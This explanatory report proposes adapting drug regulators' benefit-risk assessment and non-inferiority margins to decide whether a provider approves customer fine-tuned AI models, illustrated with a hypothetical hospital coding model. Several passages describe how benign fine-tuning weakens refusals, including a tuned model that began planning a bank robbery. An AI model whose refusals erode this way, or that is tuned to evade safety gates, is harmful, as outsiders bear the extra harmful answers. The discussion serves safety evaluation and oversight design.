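# Structured benefit-risk assessment for approving customer fine-tuning of frontier AI models

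## What would be approved, and what could be lost?

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on the customers' own data. Customers do this through a fine-tuning service, which does not give them the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The model that the company offers to everyone is called the released model, and the customer's version is called the tuned model. Fine-tuning can make a model much better at one job, but it can also make the model more likely to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. Before a tuned model goes into use, somebody has to decide whether the improvement is worth that risk.

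Drug regulators make similar decisions. Nearly every medicine harms some of the people who take it, but regulators approve a medicine when its benefits outweigh its harms for a stated use. They document this judgement in a benefit-risk assessment. A fine-tuning service could perhaps use one to permit a stated loss of safety in return for a demonstrated gain in capability, but that depends first on what fine-tuning changes.

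### How a model gains abilities and learns to refuse

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, describes these stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little tendency to act as a helpful assistant or refuse requests.

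In post-training, developers teach the model how to behave by showing it example answers, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. A program can often check whether mathematics or code is right, but for manners and judgement developers mostly rely on human preferences. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two common methods of teaching refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. If they prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for explosives, refusals of that sort become more likely. Direct preference optimisation also uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but trains the model on them directly.

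A model therefore learns to refuse late in training, when it already has most of its knowledge. Anthropic described this order in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It also said that it gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Providers also put separate filters around a model to block harmful requests and answers. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more of these filters. A customer's fine-tuning changes the weights, which store both the model's abilities and its refusals.

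### Two ways to tune a released model

Tuning on example answers is the simpler method. The customer uploads prompts, each paired with the desired answer. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten pairs and suggests starting with fifty. One pair might be the note "follow-up visit, type 2 diabetes, no complications" and the answer "E11.9", the standard diagnosis code for that condition. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the uploaded answers more probable. If training works, the model will code new notes the same way.

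Tuning on rewards needs a grader, a program that scores each answer. The service samples several answers to every prompt, scores them and, over many rounds, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* illustrated the method with questions about an invented company's security policy. One question was whether the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy did not mention, so the correct verdict was "needs review". Half the score came from matching the verdict exactly, and half from another model's rating of the explanation between 0 and 1. An answer of "yes" with an explanation rated 0.5 would score 0.25, while the correct verdict with an explanation rated 1 would score 1. The method only works if the model already succeeds sometimes and if qualified people agree on what success is.

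OpenAI closed its service to new customers in May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. But the methods are general, and Microsoft (2026) was advising its own customers on graders in April of that year.

Training on harmless examples can still weaken refusals, because it pushes the model towards the customer's answers and usually includes nothing to preserve the old refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They found that all of the models still separated harmful from harmless requests internally, but the separation had shrunk at the point where the answer begins in models that refused less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) makes the related argument that tuning disrupts the pathway from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

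### A hospital group applies

A hypothetical hospital group in the United States wants a model to code its clinical notes. Hospitals there must attach standard codes for diagnoses and services to the claims they send to insurers. The work is slow and people often get it wrong. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the accuracy of manual coding ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, with a median near 80% in some settings. Errors delay payment, lead insurers to deny claims and distort the data that researchers later use.

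The application is realistic. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* includes assigning diagnosis codes, and NBC Miami reported that the health technology company Ambience had tuned a coding model through OpenAI's reward-based service and tested it against codes agreed by a panel of clinicians. Cook and colleagues, who work for Veradigm and Snowflake, obtained a large gain by tuning an open model, although their training and test notes were both synthetic. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) also reports a substantial improvement in coding German tumour diagnoses.

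Suppose the hospital group tunes the released model on notes coded by its own experts, then tests it on 1,000 notes it held back. The tuned model codes 900 of them correctly. The released model codes 700 correctly on its own and 820 with a code-lookup tool. The capability gain is the improvement over the best available alternative, so it is 8 percentage points, not 20. The choice of alternative matters in practice. Cook and colleagues compared their tuned model with the same model untuned and without such tools, but noted that systems that look up codes before answering have matched or beaten human coders on some narrow datasets.

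The provider meanwhile sends both models the same 1,000 requests for advice on illegal acts. The released model gives a harmful answer to 20 of them and the tuned model to 30. These shares, 2% and 3%, are the models' harmful-response rates. The safety loss is the difference:

safety loss = tuned model's rate − released model's rate = 3% − 2% = 1 percentage point

A loss this small is plausible for a tuned coding model. Cao and colleagues found that general instruction data caused most of the damage to refusals, while narrow task data, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, left them mostly intact. When asked how to rob a bank, one of their models began to plan the robbery after training on 1,600 general examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems. There were exceptions, so nobody can infer the loss from the type of data without testing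 the model.

### Who decides, and who bears the harm

The hospital group is the applicant, and the provider decides at a deployment gate, a check that the tuned model must pass before the customer may use it. The two roles are more separate in drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration's *Development & Approval Process* explains that a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must first test it and send the evidence to the agency, whose physicians, statisticians and other scientists review it. A fine-tuning provider, by contrast, trains the tuned model, runs the safety tests, judges the results and earns money if the customer goes ahead.

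The decision depends on comparing the tuned model's capability with that of the best alternative available to the hospital, and its safety with that of the released model, which the provider already offers and has tested. For Claude Opus 5, for instance, Anthropic reported both how reliably the model handled harmful requests and how seldom it refused harmless ones. Both figures are necessary because a model that refused every request would never give a harmful response but would be useless to a hospital.

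The harm and the benefit fall on different people. The hospital group gets faster payment and fewer denied claims, and the provider gets its fee. The model gives an extra harmful answer only if someone asks for it, perhaps an employee or an intruder with a stolen password, and the likely victim is an outsider who doesn't know about the arrangement. A patient who takes a medicine, by contrast, bears most of its side effects and can decline it. The test also measures only how readily the model answers harmful requests, while the number of real incidents depends on how many such requests it receives as well. A coding tool behind a hospital login may receive very few, whereas a public chatbot with the same harmful-response rate could receive a great many.

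### Three possible rules

A provider could run its approval gate in at least three ways. The settings below are invented, like the hospital's figures, and show only that the choice of rule can change the decision.

| Rule | The tuned model passes if | Illustrative setting | Hospital's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety limit | its harmful-response rate stays below a ceiling | 5% | Passes, at 3% |
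| Fixed allowable loss | its safety loss stays below a set amount | 0.5 points | Fails, at 1 point |
| Allowable loss that grows with the gain | its safety loss stays below a base amount plus a share of the capability gain | 0.5 points, plus 0.1 for each point gained | Passes: 1 point against an allowance of 1.3 |

A fixed safety limit is the easiest to run. OpenAI's guide describes one in which the company tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm, each with a preset threshold, and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. The result doesn't depend on how the released model scores. Under a 5% limit, for example, a customer could raise the failure rate ninefold, from 0.5% to 4.5%, and still pass, while an unchanged copy of a released model with a 6% failure rate would be blocked.

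A fixed allowable loss limits how much less safe a fine-tuned model can be than the released model it started from. A customer who starts with a very safe model therefore cannot let risk rise all the way to a general ceiling. The provider does not have to judge what the customer's work is worth, which is convenient, but a hospital with a large gain gets the same allowance as a novelty app with none.

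An allowable loss that grows with the gain is the closest of the three to how drug regulators weigh benefit against risk. It also requires the most work from the provider, which has to measure the gain and set an exchange rate, here a tenth of a point of safety for each point of coding accuracy. That rate trades harm to outsiders against benefit to the customer. The rule also gives customers a reason to exaggerate the gain. If the hospital group had compared its tuned model with the released model unaided, it would have reported a gain of 20 points and been allowed a loss of 2.5. With a true gain of only 2 points, the allowable loss would be 0.7, and the same model would fail.

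### The vocabulary of drug trials

Drug approval has precise terms for most of what a gate would measure. The plain-language glossary from CDISC (2025), a standards body for clinical research data, defines efficacy as how well a treatment works in the study. For the hospital group, efficacy is the share of notes coded correctly.

"Adverse effect" is the common name for harm that a treatment causes. The CDISC (2025) glossary uses two more technical terms. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a person who has received the product, whether or not the product caused it. It is called an adverse reaction when a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. The tuned model's 30 harmful answers resemble adverse events, because tuning did not necessarily cause them all. The released model gave 20 harmful answers to the same requests, so tuning accounts for a net increase of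 only 10.

An endpoint is what a trial measures and analyses. UNC's *Endpoint*, a glossary entry that repeats official American wording, calls it "a precisely defined variable intended to reflect an outcome of interest". Here the outcome of interest is injury to people, and the harmful-response rate is only a measurable stand-in for it.

A clinical trial can compare a treatment with a placebo, which looks like the treatment but contains no medicine, or with an active comparator (also called an active control), which is a real product. CenterWatch, a clinical-trials information service, counts both as comparators. For safety, the released model is an active comparator because its refusals already work to a known degree. The closest equivalent to a placebo would be a version of the model without harmlessness training.

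Finally, a confidence interval is a range, calculated from the data, that shows how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The hospital's model has a measured safety loss of 1 point. With 1,000 requests per model, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 2.4 points, so tuning may have done no damage or more than twice the damage measured. The model passed the growing allowance of 1.3 points on its measured loss alone. A provider that required the data to rule out a loss of 1.3 points would have to reject the model, even with ten times as many requests, because at the same rates the interval would still reach about 1.4 points.

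## How do drug regulators weigh benefits against harms?

American law requires a new drug to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) is the agency's guidance to companies on how it makes that judgement.

FDA reviewers already weighed benefits against risks before 2009, when the agency began developing a common format for doing so. According to FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), staff reviewed difficult past decisions, interviewed the reviewers and recorded the considerations that recurred. In 2012, Congress required a structured framework to make decisions more consistent and easier to explain, but specified that it did not change the criteria for approving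 a drug.

### The rows of the FDA's table

The Benefit-Risk Framework is a table with four rows: the condition, current treatments, benefit, and risk and risk management. It has two columns. Under "evidence and uncertainties", reviewers record the facts, the gaps in them and any assumptions used to fill the gaps. Under "conclusions and reasons", they explain what the evidence means for the decision. They then weigh the rows together in a written summary. Keeping evidence and conclusions apart helps readers tell whether two reviewers disagree about what a drug does or about whether its harms are worth accepting.

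In the row on the condition, reviewers describe who has the disease, how it progresses and how it affects patients' lives. They complete this row before describing the drug because the FDA will accept more risk in a drug for a serious illness.

The row on current treatments includes approved drugs, drugs prescribed for unapproved uses, and other treatments such as surgery. Reviewers also note which patients these treatments fail to help. The FDA is less willing to accept a serious risk if patients have many safer options, or if the drug is meant to prevent disease in people who may be healthy.

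To assess a drug's benefit, reviewers record the size of the effect with its confidence interval, how long it lasts and whether the trial's endpoint matters to patients. They also look at how the benefit varies between patients, since the average can be modest even when a few patients live much longer. To assess risk, they consider how severe and frequent each harm is, whether it is reversible and whether doctors can predict or prevent it. They also record measures that might reduce the risk, such as a warning on the label or limits on who may prescribe the drug, and any evidence that those measures work.

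The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and harms across the whole population that would take it. It may refuse a drug that some patients would be willing to risk taking, especially if nobody can identify in advance who would benefit most. It sometimes also counts harm to outsiders. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among patients and other people. Opioids are a closer precedent for fine-tuning than most medicines are, because the likely victim of a harmful answer is also an outsider.

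A fine-tuning provider could complete the same rows for the hospital group's coding model. The "condition" is slow and error-prone coding, and the current treatment is the released model with a lookup tool. The benefit is the gain of 8 percentage points, and the risk is the safety loss of 1 point, with its wide confidence interval. Risk management might consist of the hospital login. The completed rows would show that the condition is not grave and that the hospital already has a workable alternative, both of which would make a drug regulator less tolerant of risk. The provider would still have to decide whether to approve the model.

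### Uncertainty, and what companies must supply

The FDA expects uncertainty in every row, and some of it is statistical. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Other uncertainty comes from how a company ran its trial, which may have excluded older patients or people taking other medicines, or monitored participants more closely than an ordinary clinic would. A plan for managing a risk can also be uncertain if nobody has tested it or clinics would struggle to follow it.

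How much uncertainty the FDA will accept about a drug depends on how serious the condition is and what other treatments exist. For a serious disease with few treatments, it may approve a drug on less complete evidence, and if the disease is also rare, it may accept smaller trials. It is less likely to accept that much uncertainty about a drug for a minor complaint that other drugs already treat. Even when the FDA is flexible, the company must provide substantial evidence that the drug works.

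The FDA's guidance consists mostly of recommendations, but its regulations require every application for a new drug to include a summary explaining why the benefits exceed the risks. The agency recommends that companies report yes-or-no outcomes as both absolute and relative changes. For example, the hospital model's harmful-response rate rose from 2% to 3%, an absolute increase of 1 percentage point and a relative increase of 50%. The agency also recommends that companies give confidence intervals for the most important benefits and risks, explain how everyday use may differ from the trial and, in some cases, show benefits and harms side by side.

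The FDA also encourages companies to consider the final judgement when designing their trials. If they expect a serious harm, they should enrol enough people to measure it with reasonable precision and to show that the drug works. They can test safety measures during the trial, and compare the drug with an existing treatment when it is important to show that the new one is not unacceptably worse. The agency suggests discussing these plans between the mid-stage trials and the large final ones.

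Companies may submit studies of which risks patients would accept, or analyses that combine benefits and harms. The FDA advises them to choose the method for a combined analysis in advance, which reduces the temptation to pick one that favours the drug. The results may inform the FDA's decision but do not determine it.

Companies apply to many regulators, so they use a common dossier format from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and drug companies. The ICH guideline M4E(R2), finalised in 2016, covers the dossier's benefit-risk section. *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), a report by CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, summarises the guideline. A company starts by briefly explaining how it weighed the key benefits and risks, and how uncertainty affected its conclusion. It should consider the severity of the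 disease, the need for a new treatment and the plans for managing risk. It should also say whether doctors can readily identify patients who are not responding, so that they can stop taking the drug. The ICH does not prescribe a method, and a description in words is generally enough.

### Europe's effects table

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sponsored its own project to find a better method. One aim of the project, according to Pignatti's presentation *EMA benefit/risk project*, was to switch from "implicit" to "explicit" decision making. The project team recommended a sequence of steps called PrOACT-URL, which it adapted from a general book on decision making.

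The letters stand for problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. Assessors begin by describing the disease, the drug and the decision they face. They choose the good and bad effects that matter, list the options, such as approving the drug or restricting its use, and describe how each option performs. Next, they judge whether the good effects outweigh the bad. They then ask how far uncertainty weakens the conclusion and how much risk is tolerable for this product, which can depend on whether other treatments exist. Under linked decisions, they check that the judgement is consistent with similar past cases and consider what precedent it would set. The FDA's table has no separate row for consistency with past decisions, although the agency began writing its assessments down partly so that it could refer to them in later cases.

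Assessors record the consequences in an effects table, which has a row for each important effect and columns for the drug and its comparators. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) contains a hypothetical example for vandetanib, a drug for inoperable thyroid cancer, with figures from the agency's public assessment. These are some of its main entries:

| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib |
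|---|---|---|
| Median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died | 19.3 months | 30.5 months |
| Patients whose tumours shrank substantially | 13% | 45% |
| Severe diarrhoea | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Severe events linked to a disturbed heart rhythm | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Severe infections | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The full version also defines each effect, gives the best and worst values assessors could realistically expect, and has a column for remaining uncertainties. For vandetanib, the team noted that the main trial's follow-up was short compared with how long patients would need the drug, so more serious heart problems might emerge later.

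An effects table lets a reader quickly see that patients gained about 11 months and that an extra 12 in every 100 had a severe heart-related event. The FDA's rows give more background, such as how ill the patients are and what other treatments they could take. Neither table has a rule for how many months would justify the heart problems. The EMA team left that to the assessors' judgement in most cases and reserved full numerical weighting for difficult or contentious ones. Effects tables have since become a regular part of the EMA's public assessment reports, according to EUPATI's *Benefit-risk evaluation at the time of approval*.

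The CIOMS working group, which had more than forty members from regulators, industry and universities, compared these approaches and found their main components quite similar. Its own framework has much the same contents as the FDA's and mainly adds advice on timing. Its 1998 predecessor covered drugs already on the market, but the 2025 report recommends starting a benefit-risk document early in development and updating it for as long as the drug is in use. It also recommends that companies design their trials around the benefits and risks that will decide the assessment, instead of assembling the comparison afterwards, and that they involve patients in choosing the key benefits and risks.

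### Natalizumab: a drug that came back

Multiple sclerosis is an inflammatory disease of the nervous system that gradually disables people. In its relapsing forms, symptoms flare up in attacks. The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri) for these forms in November 2004. The drug reduces relapses and new brain lesions, according to The Medical Letter, a bulletin on medicines. Biogen Idec and Elan (2006), the companies that sold it, said it also slowed the progression of disability.

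Three months after the approval, the manufacturer suspended sales. Two trial participants with multiple sclerosis had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral infection of the brain. FDA (2006) reported that one had died and the other was severely disabled. A third patient, who had taken the drug for the bowel disorder Crohn's disease, was also found to have died of PML. The FDA put the clinical trials on hold.

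The Medical Letter put the number of treated patients at about 3,000, which makes the observed risk 1 in 1,000. With only three cases, that estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340. Researchers then re-examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug and found no new cases (NIH, *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases*, 2006). This made it much less likely that doctors had missed infections during the trials, but it could not show the risk over many years of treatment. Both of the infected patients with multiple sclerosis had also been taking other drugs that affect the immune system, so nobody knew whether natalizumab would be safer on its own.

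In March 2006, an FDA advisory committee considered whether to return the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab to the market. In a briefing written before the meeting and quoted by Psychiatric Times, agency staff said "it is unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable". Patients and their families told the committee how much the drug had helped and said patients were willing to keep taking it despite the danger. All 12 members voted to bring it back, although five opposed offering it as a first treatment.

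In June the FDA let the drug return on narrower terms. It was for patients who had not been helped by other treatments or could not tolerate them, and they were to take it without other immune-modifying drugs. Patients and prescribers both had to join a restricted distribution programme. FDAnews (2006) reported that an FDA official acknowledged more people would die and described such a return as very rare.

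The FDA had not yet created its framework in June 2006, so the entries below reconstruct what a reviewer might have written then. They draw on the agency's published accounts, including *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*.

| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Relapsing multiple sclerosis is progressive and can be very debilitating. | The disease is serious enough to justify a serious risk if the benefit is large. |
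| Current treatments | Other drugs exist, but some patients do not respond to them or cannot tolerate them. | These patients have an unmet need. Others can try another drug first. |
| Benefit | Patients had fewer relapses and new brain lesions, and their disability progressed more slowly. Many said that the drug had changed their lives. | Natalizumab is more effective than the other available drugs. |
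| Risk and risk management | PML struck 3 of about 3,000 patients and killed 2. Doctors cannot predict, prevent or cure it. The effects of long treatment, and of taking the drug alone, are unknown. The company proposes compulsory registration, a brain scan before treatment and regular check-ups. | The risk is rare but grave, and the estimate is imprecise. Avoiding other immune drugs may lower it. Monitoring may catch cases early and help to explain them. |
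| Overall conclusion | | The benefits outweigh the risks for patients who have no satisfactory alternative, provided that they take the drug alone and under the programme's restrictions. |

The drug's known danger had hardly changed since the suspension. The FDA was more confident in the count of cases and had better evidence of the benefit, but it also limited the approval to a narrower group of patients under closer supervision. Much of the decision therefore depended on the rows on current treatments and risk management.

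It is harder to reconstruct how the FDA weighed the benefit against the risks. If the risk was 1 in 1,000, someone had to judge how many avoided relapses, and how much delayed disability, would justify one probable death or severe disability among 1,000 patients. When the FDA retold the case in 2013, it concluded that the benefit outweighed the risks but gave no figure for either. In its 2006 questions and answers for the public, it described the risks at length but did not quantify the benefit. The agency's reviewers had the trial data, but a member of the public could not have worked out from these explanations how large a benefit was enough.

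Later evidence showed that taking natalizumab alone did not eliminate the risk of PML. In August 2008, FDA's *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri) Information* (2006), which the agency kept updating, reported two new cases in Europe, both in patients who had taken natalizumab alone for more than a year. By then about 39,000 people worldwide had received the drug, 12,000 of them for at least a year. The FDA still believed that taking it alone might be less risky than combining it with other drugs that affect the immune system. The agency left the drug on the market and worked with the manufacturer on a new warning for the label.

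### Better decisions or better paperwork?

The FDA hired a contractor, Eastern Research Group, to evaluate the framework, and summarised the results in *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018). The contractor studied 43 applications, read 142 documents and interviewed 104 FDA staff, 45 company representatives and 154 outsiders, including patients and doctors.

It found completed frameworks in 87% of the relevant review documents, and in almost all of the later ones. Three-quarters of the staff saw some value in the framework for organising and documenting their thinking or for summarising a review. A quarter thought its main use was to explain decisions to outsiders. On average, staff, companies and outsiders rated the completed tables between good and excellent for clarity and usefulness. The contractor also had an FDA expert draw up new tables from the detailed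 reviews without seeing the original tables, and the two sets matched well.

These are good results for a method of documentation, but weak evidence that the framework improved decisions, because the contractor did not compare decisions made with and without it. The matching tables show that reviewers summarised their reviews faithfully, which they could have done even if they had filled in the tables after reaching their conclusions. Some staff said the framework helped them organise their thoughts, and that may have changed a few judgements, but nobody measured it. The FDA planned a second evaluation for 2021, with the first as its baseline, to examine how reviewers across the agency applied the framework.

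The agency publishes the tables for drugs it approves, but at the time of the evaluation it did not publish information about applications it had turned down. Patients and other outsiders told the contractor they would like to see that information too.

### The argument over a formula

The FDA's table lists the benefits, the risks and a conclusion, but not how much each benefit and risk counted. Critics complain that this leaves out the most important step. Large drug companies had pressed the agency for more than a decade to adopt a quantitative formula, according to *Benefit-Risk Math*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2020) also reported that many people with a stake in drug approval wanted to explore more quantitative approaches.

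In 2013 the FDA explained why it refused to calculate an overall score. Reviewers would have to give every benefit and risk a numerical weight, and the agency called the judgements behind those weights "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". It feared that a complicated model would hide those judgements from the public. It also thought that formulas suited yes-or-no questions, whereas many approvals depend on conditions such as monitoring. The agency does want numbers for the individual benefits and harms, but it wants people to weigh them and explain their reasoning in words.

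Anyone who concludes that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks has already given them some relative weight, and that weight is just as debatable when it isn't stated as a number. This weakens the objection that numerical weights are arbitrary. The FDA has described how two experts could agree on all the facts about a drug and still disagree about accepting its risks. A written explanation may show why they disagree without showing by how much.

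Natalizumab illustrates the agency's point about conditions. A single score comparing the drug with a placebo would not have addressed the question that mattered in 2006, which was who should take it and under what supervision. But a scoring model could address that question by rating each version of the approval separately, and the EMA team expressly allowed assessors to list a restricted use as a separate option.

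The FDA's approach also depends on reviewers who do not work for the company hoping to sell the drug, and the agency publishes its reasons when it approves one. A fine-tuning provider earns money when it approves a request, so it could easily give the customer's gain a little more weight each time without anyone outside noticing. This would be harder if the provider had to announce, before seeing any test results, the largest safety loss it would accept, as drug companies do in some trials.

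## How do regulators fix the largest loss they will accept?

Companies usually show that a drug works by comparing it with a placebo. If the disease is serious and already has an effective treatment, this would mean withholding that treatment from some participants, which is usually unethical. The company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which compares its drug with the existing one. It then has to show that any loss of benefit is smaller than an amount fixed before the trial began, called the non-inferiority margin. FDA gives companies guidance on choosing the margin in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

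### Presuming that the new drug is worse

Most statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data contradict it. In a placebo trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does not work, so a company that runs a small or careless trial will probably fail to win approval. Starting from "no difference" would be risky when comparing two active drugs, because a trial of 20 patients would rarely find a significant difference, and the company could present that result as evidence that its drug was just as good.

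A non-inferiority trial therefore reverses the hypotheses. If C is the benefit of the current drug, T is the benefit of the drug under test and M is the margin, they are:

- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse by the margin or more)
- Alternative hypothesis: C − T < M (the new drug is worse by less than the margin, or is no worse at all)

Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for C − T, and the new drug passes only if the upper end of the interval is below M. A drug that is worse by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing. A smaller trial produces a wider interval, so a company that enrols fewer patients reduces its drug's chance of passing.

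### Deriving the margin

Suppose that in past trials 30% of patients on a placebo had a heart attack within a year, compared with 20% of those on the standard drug. The standard drug prevented 10 heart attacks per 100 patients, with a 95% interval of 7 to 13.

Regulators first make a conservative estimate of the standard drug's whole effect, called M1. They usually take the lower end of the interval, which is 7 points here. If patients taking a new drug have 7 more events per 100 than patients taking the standard drug, the new drug might be no better than a placebo. The company must therefore rule out a loss of 7 points to show that its drug works at all.

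The second step is to decide how much of that effect patients could acceptably lose. This smaller amount, M2, is a matter of medical judgement. If doctors insist on keeping at least half of the 7-point effect, M2 is 3.5 points.

The table shows three invented results. The group sizes are roughly what each interval would require.

| New drug | Extra events per 100 patients, compared with the standard drug | 95% interval | Patients per group | Result with a margin of 3.5 |
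|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 to 3 | 2,000 | Passes |
| B | 1 | −2.5 to 4.5 | 1,000 | Fails |
| C | 2 | 1 to 3 | 12,700 | Passes, although it is significantly worse |

Drug B fails because its trial could not rule out a loss of 4.5 points. The trial did rule out a loss of 7, so it is evidence that B works, but not that B keeps half of the standard drug's effect. Drug C did worse than B on average, but its trial was so large that the interval is narrow. The whole interval lies above zero, so C is almost certainly worse than the standard drug. The interval also lies below 3.5, which makes C non-inferior.

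The FDA guidance gives an example of a result like C's and counts it as a pass. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) also counts such a result as a pass, and adds that anyone who finds it unacceptable has chosen the wrong margin. The term "non-inferior" is misleading because it means that a drug is worse by no more than the permitted amount.

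The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. In earlier placebo trials, streptokinase, an older clot-dissolving drug, had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The lower limit of that estimate, 2.1 points, became M1. The agency wanted reteplase to keep at least half of the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

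### What the trial cannot check for itself

A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so researchers cannot measure how well the standard drug worked in that trial. They have to assume it worked about as well as it did in earlier trials.

This assumption can fail if the trial lacked assay sensitivity, the regulators' term for the ability to detect a bad drug. American regulations state that similar results can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". The two groups will look alike if patients skip their pills, if many of them do not have the disease, or if staff record the outcomes carelessly. These mistakes can help a bad drug pass a non-inferiority trial, whereas in a placebo trial they make a good drug look useless, which hurts the company. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other group's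 treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A safety test for AI models would have the same weakness if its harmful requests were so crude that every model refused them.

For some conditions, even a careful trial may lack this sensitivity. Effective drugs for depression, anxiety and insomnia often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials. The best solution is to add a placebo group when that is ethical. If the standard drug beats the placebo by about the usual amount, the trial could distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one.

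The second assumption, constancy, is that the standard drug's effect is still as large as it was in the old trials. Suppose better general care has halved the rate of heart attacks since then, to 15% on a placebo and 10% on the standard drug. The standard drug now prevents only 5 heart attacks per 100 patients. A margin of 3.5 points would let a new drug lose 70% of that benefit, and a drug that passed with a margin of 7 points could be worse than no treatment.

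Streptokinase had this problem because deaths among untreated heart attack patients were falling, so the drug could no longer be expected to save 2.1 lives per 100 patients. For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA switched from percentage points to ratios because the relative reduction in deaths seemed more stable. One of these drugs, tenecteplase, was compared with alteplase, which had cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on a placebo, a reduction of at least 22%. Tenecteplase had to keep half of that 22% reduction, so its risk could be at most 0.89 times the placebo risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives 1.14, the highest acceptable ratio of deaths on tenecteplase to deaths on alteplase. The trial's upper confidence limit for this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

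Ratios help only if the relative effect has stayed the same. For example, older trials showed that ACE inhibitors reduce deaths from heart failure, but patients now take other effective medicines, and the FDA does not know how much an ACE inhibitor adds to them. A non-inferiority trial cannot measure this, because everyone in it receives an active drug. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) therefore recommends relying on such a trial when the standard drug's effect is large, precisely known and relevant to the new setting.

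### Two ways to combine the evidence

The calculations so far have used the fixed-margin method, which makes two pessimistic assumptions. It takes the lower end of the interval from the old trials, 7 points instead of 10, and the upper end of the interval from the new trial. Both estimates are unlikely to be that far wrong at the same time.

The synthesis method combines the two sources of uncertainty in one calculation, using standard errors, which measure how much an estimate varies by chance. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error in the example is 3 ÷ 1.96 = 1.53 for the old effect and 3.5 ÷ 1.96 = 1.79 for drug B's trial.

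To keep half of the standard drug's effect, B must lose less than the other half. The best estimate of half the effect is 5 points, and B's measured loss is 1 point, which leaves 4 points to spare. The two methods disagree about how uncertain that figure is:

- Fixed margin: 1.96 × (0.5 × 1.53 + 1.79) = 5.0. The true figure could be as low as −1, so B fails.
- Synthesis: 1.96 × √((0.5 × 1.53)² + 1.79²) = 3.8. The true figure is probably at least 0.2, so B passes.

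Whether a drug passes can therefore depend on the method. Synthesis allows smaller trials but relies more on constancy, because the fixed-margin method's extra caution gives some protection if the standard drug's effect has shrunk a little. The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for showing that a drug works at all, and accepts synthesis for showing that it keeps enough of the standard drug's effect. The FDA is also more flexible about M2 than about M1. It would rarely accept a drug that failed to rule out M1, but it might accept one whose trial ruled out a loss of 52% instead of the planned 50%.

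With the synthesis method, the company sets only the fraction of the existing treatment's effect that the new one must keep. It never states a margin in percentage points, so doctors cannot debate in advance whether, say, 3.5 extra heart attacks per 100 patients would be tolerable.

### How small losses add up

A drug that passes can become the comparator for the next one. Suppose the standard drug is 10 points better than a placebo, and each new drug is 2 points worse than the one it replaces. Every new drug could pass with a margin of 3.5 points, but the fifth would be no better than a placebo. Statisticians call this decline biocreep. Recalculating the margin for each new comparator slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If every drug keeps half of its predecessor's effect, the benefit falls from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25.

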